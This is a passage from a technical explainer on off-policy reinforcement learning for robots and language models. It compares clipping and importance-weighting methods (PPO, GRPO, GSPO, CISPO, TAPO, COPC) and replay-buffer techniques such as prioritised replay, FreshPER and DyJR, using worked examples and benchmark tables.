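Clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability further once its ratio passes the clip limit, but the policy can still move. In the planner example, route B has a positive advantage, and its tasks stop contributing to the gradient when its probability reaches 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. Route A has a negative advantage, and its tasks keep contributing until its probability falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, enough gradient steps on one batch can raise route B's probability to 0.28. Reaching 0.7 would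 take five batches. In a neural network, where all actions share weights, updates to other actions can also change the probability of an action whose own gradient has been clipped to zero.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. Without any limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. With the clip, the average was 0.82 for ε = 0.2, 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty in place of the clip scored 0.74.

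PPO still averages its objective over states that the old policy visited. Clipping helps indirectly, because a policy that has changed little also visits similar states. But it does not correct for a shift that another module caused. In the planner example, the solver's own ratios are all 1, so clipping has no effect, however much the mix of tasks changes.

### From robots to language models

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which applies PPO's clipped term to each token of an answer. PPO usually needs a critic, a second network that predicts values, to compute advantages. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token of answer i the advantage

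A_i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, with reward 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each token of a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each token of a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The importance weights matter only on later gradient steps on the same batch, or when the data were already stale at the first step.

Do they matter much even then? Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that the clip does most of the work. They consider a learner that wants higher reward and pays a penalty, τ times the KL divergence, for moving away from its current policy. For the best such policy, the quantity

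reward(y) − τ · log( π(y) / π_current(y) )

is the same for every answer y to a prompt. Take the squared difference of this quantity between two answers, sum over all pairs in the group, and take one gradient step from the current policy. The result is proportional to (reward − group mean) · ∇log π(y), summed over the answers, which is GRPO's update without ratios and without division by the standard deviation. The derivation never requires the current policy to have written the answers.

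It does not show that the updates improve the policy. Yao and colleagues give an example with three possible actions in which badly balanced data can lead the unweighted update to a worse policy, so training still requires limiting the size of each update or improving the data. In their experiments with GRPO, clipping mattered much more than importance weights, and they could often widen the clipping range far beyond its usual values and learn faster without losing stability.

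### Which ratio to clip

GRPO's weight covers a single token and omits the state ratio, which is the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens. Later methods change either how much text the weight covers or how clipping affects the weight.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives all tokens of an answer the same weight. *HISPO* (2026) writes it as

s = (w_1 · w_2 · … · w_T)^(1/T)

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios in an answer of T tokens. GSPO clips s once for the whole answer, so either every token contributes or none does. Because s varies far less than a single token's ratio, the clipping range is narrow, from about 0.0003 below 1 to about 0.0004 above.

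Taking the root keeps the numbers stable, but the result is no longer an importance weight. An answer of 20,000 tokens with s = 1.0004 is about 3,000 times likelier under the new policy than under the old one, yet GSPO weights it by 1.0004. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that the shared weight also blurs which tokens deserve credit, and that cautious clip limits can slow learning. As Cai and colleagues point out, an answer that drifts too far overall is dropped from the update entirely, including stretches where the policies still agree. Opposite drifts can also cancel in the mean, which leaves badly shifted stretches in the update.

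CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization) keeps the single-token ratio but changes the effect of the clip. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large language model, traces the method to a problem with tokens that had low probability under the old policy, which stopped contributing after the first update on a batch. PPO's clip affects rare tokens most because it limits the relative change in a token's probability. A token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, since that would require a probability of 108%.

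CISPO's gradient for one token is

clip(w) · A · ∇log π(token)

where the learner treats clip(w) as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. With w = 1.3 and A = +1, PPO's gradient is zero, but under an upper limit of 1.2 CISPO's is 1.2 · ∇log π. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes the same distinction: clipping the objective can remove a token's signal, whereas clipping the weight only bounds its size. V-trace's policy gradient has the same form, with a capped ratio in front of an advantage.

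Because CISPO keeps every gradient, it also doesn't stop raising a token's probability after a large increase. If a token has already become five times more likely, CISPO still pushes it up with a weight of 1.2. Reports of its performance conflict. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a newer family of models still trained with CISPO, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the highest eventual performance among recent algorithms. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, it did better than GRPO on mathematics but worse on code.

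### TAPO and the text so far

Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), which Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to restore the missing state ratio. Its derivation starts from the expected reward written as an average over old answers, J(π) = E[W · R], where W is the product of all token ratios and R is the reward. The gradient of W is W times the sum of ∇log π over the tokens, so each token's term is initially multiplied by all of W.

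The next step splits W at token t. Given the text up to and including that token, the later ratios times the reward average to the reward that the current policy would expect if it finished the answer itself. Subtracting the average value of the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged and turns this reward into an advantage. This leaves the exact gradient from the previous section, with the state ratio and the action ratio combined into one weight for token t:

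R_t = w_1 · w_2 · … · w_t

Because R_t is too noisy, TAPO replaces it with its t-th root, the geometric mean of the ratios so far. Under the normal model from the previous section, with log-ratios of variance σ², the standard deviation of this root is about σ/√t, and TAPO narrows its clip range at the same 1/√t rate. The limits start at 0.2 on either side of 1 for the first token and end at 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above 1 for the last. For an answer of 20,000 tokens, the upper limit would be about 0.019 above 1 at token 100, 0.005 at token 1,000 and 0.001 at token 10,000.

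Cai and colleagues compared TAPO with ten other methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model without instruction tuning. Each training iteration generated 1,024 answers of up to 20,000 tokens and took eight gradient steps on them. They trained separate models for mathematics and code and tested each on four benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025 for mathematics and Codeforces for code. Scores are percentages averaged over eight attempts. The untrained model scored 8.2 on mathematics and 28.3 on code.

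| Method | Weight on token t | Clip | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ratio of that token | 0.2 on either side | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | ratio of that token, capped | limits the weight, keeps the gradient | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| GSPO | geometric mean over the whole answer | about 0.0003 to 0.0004 | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| TAPO | geometric mean up to that token | from 0.2 down to about 0.0003 to 0.0004 | 41.0 | 58.6 |

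TAPO also had the highest average score on two smaller models trained for mathematics. It scored 14.6 against GRPO's 11.1 with 1.7 billion parameters, and 29.5 against 24.2 with 4 billion. In the 8-billion-parameter mathematics runs, GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed while TAPO kept improving. The table does not show this collapse because Cai and colleagues scored the best checkpoint of each run.

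### Does TAPO correct the state shift?

The scores show that TAPO works well in this setting, but Cai and colleagues' explanation for them is doubtful. If one 1,000-token prefix is 7 times as likely under the new policy as under the old, and another is a third as likely, their exact weights are 7 and 1/3, a factor of 21 apart. TAPO uses the thousandth roots of these weights, 1.0019 and 0.9989, which are 0.3% apart. It therefore trains on the two prefixes in almost the same proportions as it would without weights.

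The variance theorem of Cai and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. As the text gets longer, the root approaches a constant, so its variance goes to zero, and weighting every token by the same constant only rescales the gradient. Late in an answer, TAPO corrects less than GRPO. A token with an action ratio of 1.15 gets a weight of 1.15 in GRPO, but at position 1,000 the same ratio changes TAPO's weight by about 0.014%.

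The only part of R_t that TAPO retains is a measure of drift, which determines when the clip stops a token's gradient. GRPO's clip, by contrast, ignores everything before the current token. TAPO's limit is still fairly loose, since at token 1,000 of a 20,000-token answer, the text so far can be about 200 times likelier than before without triggering the clip.

Cai and colleagues changed one component at a time in their ablations, and the results fit this reading. Training collapsed suddenly when they removed the clip but kept the geometric mean, so the weights alone do not stabilise it. A fixed clip of 0.2 let the policy drift too far late in the answers, and a fixed clip at GSPO's level slowed learning. Training with the exact product R_t eventually collapsed even when they dropped samples with extreme products.

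Another variant, which multiplied the geometric mean of the earlier ratios by the full ratio of the current token, also failed. That product is close to GRPO's ordinary token ratio, so the failure suggests that the quantity used for clipping matters. But the variant changed both the clip and the weight, so the result can't separate their effects. The missing experiment would keep TAPO's clip and set every weight to 1. If the scores held up, the gain would come from leaving out drifted tokens rather than from restoring the right mix of states.

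RIPO, an earlier method with the same lead author as TAPO, keeps GRPO's single-token ratio and changes the clipping rule, but has no state correction. It scored 40.5 on mathematics and 57.2 on code, against TAPO's 41.0 and 58.6, and was slightly ahead on two of the four mathematics contests. Together with the GRPO results of Yao and colleagues, these scores make better clipping the more likely source of most of TAPO's gain.

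*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which appeared five months earlier, does reweight by the text so far. It uses the exact product R_t as the weight and lets the clip limits on log R_t widen as √t. Dividing log R_t and its limits by t makes the limits scale as 1/√t, so the clip has the same basic shape as TAPO's, and the main difference is the size of the weight inside it. The method scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO on mathematics problems with a code tool, for models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. Answers were at most 8,000 tokens long, so the result does not show that exact products would work at 20,000.

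Zhang and colleagues prove that their weight gives an unbiased gradient if the advantage is that of the current policy. In practice they, like Cai and colleagues, use GRPO's advantage, which is computed from the rewards of answers that the old policy completed. With that advantage, an unbiased gradient also requires the ratios of the later tokens, as the previous section noted.

### Old continuations make old advantages

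*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) calls this problem advantage staleness. Suppose a single model chooses between routes A and B and then solves the task, and an update raises its success by route A from 50% to 90%, while route B stays at 80%. In the old rollouts, route A still does worse. Even if the weight on the choice of route is exactly right, the gradient will push the model towards route B, which is now the worse route.

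Their method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction (COPC), uses a critic V and the same kind of one-step error as V-trace, δ_j = r_j + γ · V(s_{j+1}) − V(s_j). PPO commonly adds up these errors to get the advantage. COPC first multiplies the later ones by clipped ratios:

A_t = δ_t + Σ (γλ)^(j−t) · clip(w_j) · δ_j, over all later tokens j

In the main experiments, COPC clips each ratio to between 0.80 and 1.28. It also drops a token from the policy update when the token's own ratio lies outside that interval, but still uses the token to train the critic.

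As with V-trace, the clip determines which policy's value the critic learns. The critic learns the old policy's value without ratios and the current policy's value with full ratios. With clipped ratios, it learns the value of a policy that picks actions in proportion to b(a|s) · clip(w). For a change as large as the planner's, this policy would send 85% of tasks by route A and succeed at a rate of 0.545, barely above the old planner's 0.53. The correction is therefore mild, and it suits small changes at many tokens better than one large change.

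Hu and colleagues then ask how errors in the weight and in the advantage combine. Let Δ be the error in a token's weight and e the error in its advantage. The token's contribution is off by

(w + Δ)(A + e) − w · A = Δ · A + w · e + Δ · e

The last term means that the effect of each error on the bias depends on the other. If COPC drops a token, its weight is zero and Δ = −w, so the two terms with e cancel and an error in that token's advantage does not affect the policy update. The variance from noise in the advantage scales with the square of the weight, so a token with weight 2 contributes four times as much of this variance as a token with weight 1.

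These formulas show that the two settings interact, but not which combination is best, so Hu and colleagues varied both intervals and tested the models on AIME 2025. Widening the interval for advantage ratios improved the results when the interval for dropping tokens was narrow, but made them worse when it was wide. This held at staleness limits of 8, 12 and 16 updates.

Fuller reweighting of advantages helped when a strict filter had already removed the tokens with extreme ratios. That makes sense if extreme ratios are the main source of noise. Hu and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off, in which stronger correction on one side favours weaker correction on the other. Their wording is confusing because they call a narrow interval strong correction, yet an advantage interval of zero width leaves the advantages uncorrected.

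The main comparison used Qwen3-4B-Instruct for mathematics with a code tool and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for question answering with a search engine. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks and seven question-answering benchmarks. AReaL, the strongest competitor on both tasks, corrects for stale data separately from its limit on each policy update.

| Method | Mathematics with code | Search |
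|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| AReaL | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC with uncorrected advantages | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

The last two rows isolate the correction to the advantages, which adds about 2 points on mathematics and 4 on search. On mathematics, dropping tokens with extreme ratios accounts for more of the gain over PPO, about 4.5 of 6.7 points. The comparison with V-trace is less controlled, since that run also lacked PPO's normalisation of advantages and its clipping of value updates. COPC's extra calculations added only about 1% to the time per training step. TAPO's experiments don't test its weights as directly as the last two rows test COPC's correction.

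COPC does not correct the state shift either. Hu and colleagues measure bias against an ideal gradient that weights each token by its own ratio and averages over prefixes sampled from the old policy. An update with no bias by that standard would still train on the old policy's distribution of states.

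## What a replay buffer corrects and what it leaves stale

The standard replay buffer stores transitions, each recording one step's state, action, reward and next state. The learner trains on random batches of these transitions, and once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (Schlegel, Chung and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Long-Ji Lin, who in 1992 proposed replay as a biologically plausible way to reuse experience. Replay became common after 2015, when Mnih and colleagues combined it with a neural network in the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that outplayed humans on a range of Atari video games.

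A buffer's contents are a mixture of past policies' data. If a share c_i of the buffer comes from policy π_i, its state distribution is

d^buffer(s) = Σ c_i · d^(π_i)(s)

Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, calculate the age of the transitions in DQN's replay buffer. DQN stores a million transitions and updates its network once every four actions, so the oldest transition comes from a policy 250,000 updates behind the current one, and the average age is about half that. With batches of 32, the learner uses each transition about eight times before it leaves the buffer.

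Reusing stored experience reduces interaction with the environment, which is often the slowest part of training. Random sampling helps because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so a batch of consecutive steps would give the network little variety. The buffer also lets the agent keep learning from a rare reward long after finding it.

A replay buffer delays and smooths the shift, so the training data change slowly while the policy changes quickly, but it does not give the learner the current state distribution. A stored transition remains an accurate sample of how the environment responds, unless that environment included other agents that were also learning. However, the transition may appear more or less often in the buffer than it would under the current policy, and anything the learner computed from its old policy, such as an advantage, goes out of date.

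### Why Q-learning needs no action weights

DQN, like Retrace, estimates action values Q(s, a). One-step Q-learning moves each estimate towards

r + γ · (largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Given s and a, the environment alone determines the reward r and the next state s′. The policy that chose a affects only how often the pair (s, a) appears in the buffer. In the planner example, the old rollouts therefore give correct estimates of 0.50 for route A and 0.80 for route B without importance weights, and the learner can pick the better route.

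By taking the largest value, the learner also estimates the value of always choosing the best-looking action, even if the agent that gathered the data often did something else. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classic grid task whose shortest path runs along a cliff. Q-learning settles on the path along the edge, although an agent that still explores at random will sometimes fall off. SARSA, which learns from the action the agent takes next, settles on a longer and safer path.

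A policy gradient averages over the current policy's own actions, so it has no such exemption. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the planner's probability p of choosing route B, through a logistic function. Then ∇log π is 1 − p for a route B task and −p for a route A task. At p = 0.7, the true gradient of the success rate is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.063, which pushes p up. The old rollouts without weights give

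0.9 × 0.5 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.291

This has the wrong sign because most of the old tasks took route A, so most of the old successes did too. With the weights 1/3 and 7, the sum is 0.063, which is the true gradient. Subtracting the old average of 0.53 from each result also restores the sign, but it gives a gradient of 0.027, less than half the true size. GRPO makes a similar subtraction, which may help explain why it often doesn't need ratios.

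### Why the mix of states still matters

If the learner keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, the mix of states affects only how fast each entry becomes accurate. A neural network shares its weights across states, so reducing its error in one state can increase its error in another, and training favours the states that appear most often. In an extreme case, the solver's critic has no input showing which route a task arrived by. It can learn only the average success rate in its training data, so on the old data it learns 0.53 instead of 0.71.

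The wrong mix of transitions can make the estimates diverge as well as bias them. Q-learning bootstraps, so its training target contains its own prediction for the next state. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The network has one weight, w. It predicts w for an action that leads from a first state to a second, and 2w for the action with the highest predicted value in the second state, which ends the episode. If w starts above zero, replaying the first transition with step size α changes w by α · (2γ − 1) · w, which raises it whenever γ is above one half. Replaying the second lowers it by 4αw.

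An agent that follows these estimates takes both actions equally often, so w shrinks to its correct value. But old policies may have avoided the second action, and at γ = 0.99, w grows without limit if the first transition makes up more than about 80% of the draws. Researchers call this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. It can destabilise learning even though every transition in the buffer is accurate and one-step Q-learning needs no action weights.

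### Prioritised replay

DQN draws every stored transition with equal probability. Schaul and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2015, proposed drawing the surprising ones more often. In their method, the priority p_i of a transition is the size of its latest prediction error plus a small constant, and the chance of drawing it is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

The exponent α here is a setting between 0, which gives uniform draws, and 1, which makes draws fully proportional to priority. Since this changes the mix of training data, the method multiplies each update by

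w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β, divided by the largest such weight

where N is the number of stored transitions and β rises to 1 during training.

Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 transitions, one with priority 10 and the rest with priority 1. With α = 1, the learner draws the high-priority transition ten times as often as any other. With β = 1, each update from that transition has a tenth of the weight of an update from any other. On average, the result is the same as with uniform draws, but the learner makes ten small updates from the high-priority transition instead of one large one.

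The correction therefore restores the buffer's own mixture. This removes the bias that prioritisation introduced but does not change the gap between the buffer and the current policy.

### Buffer size and the age of its contents

Enlarging a buffer both adds variety and keeps data for longer. Fedus and colleagues separated these effects by also changing how much new data the agent collected per update. They ran Rainbow, a successor to DQN, three times on each of 14 Atari games, with the same number of training updates throughout. The figures are median percentage changes in score from the default setting, a buffer of a million transitions in which the oldest data came from the policy 250,000 updates earlier.

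| Age of oldest policy, in updates | 100,000 stored | 1 million stored | 10 million stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −74.9 | −77.4 | −54.6 |
| 2.5 million | −78.1 | −56.8 | +28.7 |
| 250,000 | −70.0 | 0 | +18.3 |
| 25,000 | −31.9 | +16.9 | not run |

Larger buffers and fresher contents both generally helped, but some of these gains required far more interaction. Filling a buffer with 10 million transitions while keeping its oldest policy at 250,000 updates old takes ten times as many game steps as the default. It is fairer to compare settings where the agent collects the same amount of new data per update. Across these settings, the score rises from −31.9 to 0 to +28.7 as the buffer grows from 100,000 transitions to 10 million and the age of its oldest policy grows from 25,000 updates to 2.5 million, so extra variety outweighed extra age.

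With the largest buffer, fresher data lowered median performance. Fedus and colleagues traced the drop to *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games where rewards are very hard to find. Agents trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find those rewards, which supports keeping rare events in the buffer for a long time.

DQN itself gained nothing from a tenfold larger buffer (+0.1%). The difference turned out to be Rainbow's n-step returns, which add up several real rewards before turning to a prediction. With n = 3, the target is

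r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + γ³ · (largest Q(s_{t+3}, a) over all actions a)

Adding n-step returns to DQN let it benefit from the larger buffer, and removing them from Rainbow took the benefit away. Prioritised replay made no significant difference. It is odd that n-step returns help, because Q-learning needs no importance weights for actions with one-step returns but does need them with n-step returns. The old policy chose the second and third actions, and Rainbow does not correct for that.

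Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations for why n-step returns help DQN use a larger buffer. The first was that n-step returns stabilise learning because they multiply the prediction by γ³ instead of γ, but giving one-step DQN the same smaller multiplier did not help it use a larger buffer. The second was that a larger buffer averages out the extra noise of n-step returns. When they removed a source of randomness from the games, the gains shrank but did not disappear, so the noise explains part of the effect and the rest remained unexplained.

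### Drawing in proportion to the weights

Sampling from the buffer can also replace importance weights. Schlegel and colleagues' method, importance resampling, draws each stored transition with probability proportional to its ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s) and then makes an unweighted update. In the planner's old data, the ratios of the 900 route A tasks add up to 300 and those of the 100 route B tasks to 700. Batches therefore contain 30% route A and 70% route B tasks on average, the same proportions the new planner would send.

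An importance weight of 7 multiplies one update by 7, which can destabilise a network, while resampling spreads the same influence over several ordinary updates. Resampling also wastes less computation on samples whose weights are close to zero. Its average update has the same small bias as self-normalised importance sampling, and multiplying the update by the average ratio in the buffer removes that bias. For instance, if 110 old tasks had happened to go by route B, the average ratio would be 1.07.

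Schlegel and colleagues tested the method on predicting returns for a fixed target policy. In a grid of four rooms, the target policy always moved down. The behaviour policy moved mostly at random but chose down only 5% of the time in 25 states, so the importance ratio for moving down in those states was 20. Resampling needed fewer updates than ordinary importance weighting or V-trace and worked over a wider range of learning rates. It also did best in a car-racing simulator where a network learned from images.

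Resampling adds no information, so the learner still has only 100 distinct route B tasks and an effective sample size of 200. Schlegel and colleagues use only action ratios, so their batches keep the behaviour policy's state distribution. They expect the method to extend to state ratios, which the solver would need. Every policy update during training also changes every ratio in the buffer. For a language model, keeping the drawing probabilities exact would require running the new model over every stored answer after each update.

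### Replay for language models

Yang and colleagues found in their survey that reinforcement learning for language models is still almost entirely on-policy. Developers generate answers, take a few gradient steps and throw the answers away. Generating new answers takes fairly few resources for plain text, but many when the model uses tools. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search agent that answers 128 questions eight times each, with up to five searches per answer, for a total of up to 5,120 searches in one round of training.

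The FreshPER method keeps a large buffer and lets priorities decay with age. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) instead delete everything older than ten training steps. *DyJR* (2026) introduces Dynamic Jensen-Shannon Replay, which keeps recent correct answers and uses them to preserve alternatives instead of rewarding those answers again.

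| | FreshPER | Yoo and colleagues | *DyJR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored unit | whole episode, with all turns and tool results | single answer, with its original advantage | single correct answer |
| Age rule | priority falls by half about every 350 gradient steps | deletion after 10 training steps | deletion after 8 training steps |
| Priority | size of the reward × age factor | size of the advantage | none among stored answers |
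| Use | two replayed batches after each fresh one | one replayed answer for every two fresh ones, in the same batch | a penalty on one stored answer for every eight fresh ones |

FreshPER's age factor is exp(−age/τ), with τ = 500 by default. Ma and colleagues derive its form from the effective sample size, which is at most n · exp(−KL) for n old samples, and from the rough assumption that the KL divergence grows by a constant amount per gradient step. In practice, τ is a setting to tune. They compared FreshPER with on-policy training and with ordinary prioritised replay, which lacks the age factor, on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The figures are each run's best score. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is scored from −1 to 3, and the other tasks by success rate.

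| Task | On-policy | Prioritised replay, no age factor | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| Frozen-lake maze, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| Frozen-lake maze, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

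Naive replay did worse than no replay on every task, probably because its priorities never expire. A big early success keeps its high priority, so the learner keeps returning to an answer that the current model might never write. The right decay rate depended on the task. On simple Sokoban, the best score was 2.30 with τ = 500, 1.50 with τ = 1,000 and −0.90 with τ = 1,500. On the text maze, the slower rates did better.

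The comparison with naive replay isolates the age factor well. The comparison with on-policy training is less controlled, because FreshPER trains on two replayed batches for each fresh one, while the on-policy run uses each batch for a single update. Extra passes over the fresh batch might have produced some of the same gain. Replay brought no real benefit on an easy navigation task or on school mathematics that the model could already do.

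### Keeping fresh rollouts in every batch

Yoo and colleagues store individual answers because the useful ones are often a minority within their group. If one of eight answers is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Their buffer draws answers in proportion to the square root of the advantage's absolute value, so it replays the correct answer about 2.6 times as often as each wrong one. They deliberately omit the correction for prioritised draws because at full strength it would only bring back uniform replay.

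The main results are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model. The naive versions also delete answers after ten steps, but they draw the whole batch from one pool of old and new answers, so old answers can crowd out new ones.

| Method | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without replay | 11.2 | 15.9 | 27.8 |
| Pooled replay, uniform draws | 11.3 | 15.8 | 26.9 |
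| Pooled replay, preferring groups with mixed results | 11.4 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Full method | 11.8 | 16.5 | 29.4 |

The gain of 1.7 points on the largest model is smaller than the method's standard deviation of 2.3 points across three runs. The evidence is better for an improvement in the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, which rose from 42.0% to 48.9%. Part of the gain may come from extra training, since the method processes 29% more text over a full run. With the amount of training text held equal, the method led by 0.75 points in average accuracy on four contest benchmarks. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

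Keeping all the fresh answers in the batch seems to matter a great deal. When Yoo and colleagues kept their priority rule but drew from a single pool, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.5, against 26.7 for GRPO in the same single-run comparison. Raising the age limit on replayed answers from 10 steps to 60 also lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6 to 15.3. Even at 60 steps, fewer than 1% of the replayed tokens had ratios outside the clipping range. The share of clipped tokens is therefore a poor indicator of stale data, probably because it doesn't measure how small changes add up over an answer.

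Stored advantages go stale too. If the model used to solve a problem in one of every eight attempts and now solves it in half, a correct answer should have an advantage of 1, but the buffer still stores 2.65. Updating it would require generating a new group of answers to the same problem, which replay is meant to avoid. Yoo and colleagues accept this bias and rely on the ten-step limit to contain it.

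### Too much of the same success

Replaying successes is useful because they can be rare. When every answer in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In this case ARPO, a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds one stored success to the group, as Yang and colleagues describe. But repeatedly rewarding the same few answers may make the model lose its other ways of solving the problem.

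*DyJR* avoids rewarding them again. For each token of a stored answer, let u be its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the answer was written. The method adds a penalty

f(u) = u · log u − (u + 1) · log((u + 1)/2)

The penalty is zero at u = 1, where the token's probability equals its recorded value, and positive on either side. It therefore pulls the probability back towards that value, whereas another reward update would keep pushing it up. The pull is strongest when the probability has fallen to about 30% of its recorded value, and only a sixth as strong at 1%. The method is therefore better at preserving recent alternatives than at restoring ones that have almost disappeared.

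On six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29.8 with GRPO and 34.1 with *DyJR*. Two earlier methods that reward stored successes again, RLEP and Ex-GRPO, scored 31.8 and 32.6, so plain reuse also helped in these tests. A matched comparison varied both which answers were stored and how they were used. Under the simplest rule, which stores only answers to problems the model solved on every attempt, repeated rewards scored 30.1 and *DyJR*'s penalty scored 30.4. Under a broader rule, which also admits successes on harder problems when there is room, they scored 32.6 and 34.1. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the penalty, though most of these controls were single runs.

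Under the broader rule, accuracy fell as the memory window grew, from 34.1 with 8 steps to 32.9 with 16, 31.7 with 32 and 30.9 with 64. Under the strict rule, it rose from 30.4 with 8 steps to 31.3 with 32, presumably because recent successes were too scarce to fill the buffer. Old data can therefore be worth keeping when there would otherwise be almost no data, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

To measure diversity, *DyJR* used a language model to count the different strategies in 16 solutions to each of 50 problems. Before training, the model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems. This fell to 12% after training with GRPO, but only to 58% after training with *DyJR*. GRPO has no buffer, so on-policy training can greatly reduce diversity even without replay. *DyJR* did not count strategies for RLEP or Ex-GRPO, so we don't know how much repeated rewards add to the loss of diversity.

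Replay buffers can also need a lot of storage. RLEP can keep up to 64 answers for every training problem. With answers of 8,192 tokens, the token IDs took up 196 GiB for 100,000 problems, not counting any stored probabilities. *DyJR*'s buffer took up 0.41 GiB regardless of the number of problems, because its size depends on the eight-step window.

### Replay against forgetting

A buffer can also hold examples of an older skill that the model should keep while it learns a new one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study this in a simple mathematical setting where outputs form two clusters, one for the old skill and one for the new. A share β of the model's outputs falls in the old cluster.

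In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, training only on new examples drives β to zero even if the model already represents both clusters perfectly. If a share λ of the examples is replayed from the old cluster, β settles at exactly λ, so the amount of replay determines how much of the old skill the model keeps.

If the reinforcement learning objective already includes the old skill, for instance through a penalty for moving away from a target that contains both clusters, the best policy keeps the old skill without replay. Small batches are still a risk. If β, the policy's probability of producing an old output, has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 on-policy samples has a 53% chance of containing no old outputs, and the update then reflects only the new skill. Replacing an average of 10% of the samples with old ones reduces that chance to 0.06%.

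Adding old samples changes the mix, so they need weights, but these weights stay small. Let q be the current policy and p_old the distribution of the old samples. The batch comes from

b(y) = (1 − λ) · q(y) + λ · p_old(y)

The second term cannot be negative, so b(y) is at least (1 − λ) · q(y) for every output y. The importance weight q(y)/b(y) therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1 the limit is about 1.11, and with λ = 0.5 it is 2. Weights for purely old data have no such limit.

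The same method corrects the planner's buffer. Half of its rollouts are old and half are new, and overall 60% of tasks take route A and 40% take route B. The weights are therefore 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for A and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for B, and the weighted estimate is the correct value, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.8 = 0.71. The effective sample size for 1,000 rollouts is about 727, compared with 200 if all of them were old. The weights average 1 and never exceed 1/(1 − λ), so in a large sample the effective sample size is at least 1 − λ times the number of rollouts. By this measure, adding old data is never worse than using the fresh data alone.

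The bound depends on dividing by the probability under the whole mixture. FreshPER and the method of Yoo and colleagues divide only by the probability under the policy that generated the stored answer, so they have to clip their ratios. Mixture weights would require the probability of every answer, old or fresh, under both the current policy and the source of the old data. For long answers, the gain would also be small, since a typical old answer has a weight close to zero and the fresh answers would carry nearly all the total weight.

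The weights also leave the objective unchanged. In the two-cluster model with β at 1% and λ at 0.1, each old sample gets a weight of about 0.09, so together the old samples still carry 1% of the batch's total weight. Replaying them makes the estimate of that 1% more reliable. If the old skill has no value under the objective, correctly weighted replay will not preserve it.

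## What fresh sampling fixes, and what it costs

Fresh resampling discards the old rollouts that importance weighting and replay would reuse. In its strictest form, on-policy training, the current policy generates the whole batch and the learner takes only one gradient step on it. Action and state ratios are then all 1, and the advantages describe the current policy.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) measures how far training is from strictly on-policy by counting the updates per generated batch. This count is 1 in strict on-policy training and typically about 4 in GRPO.

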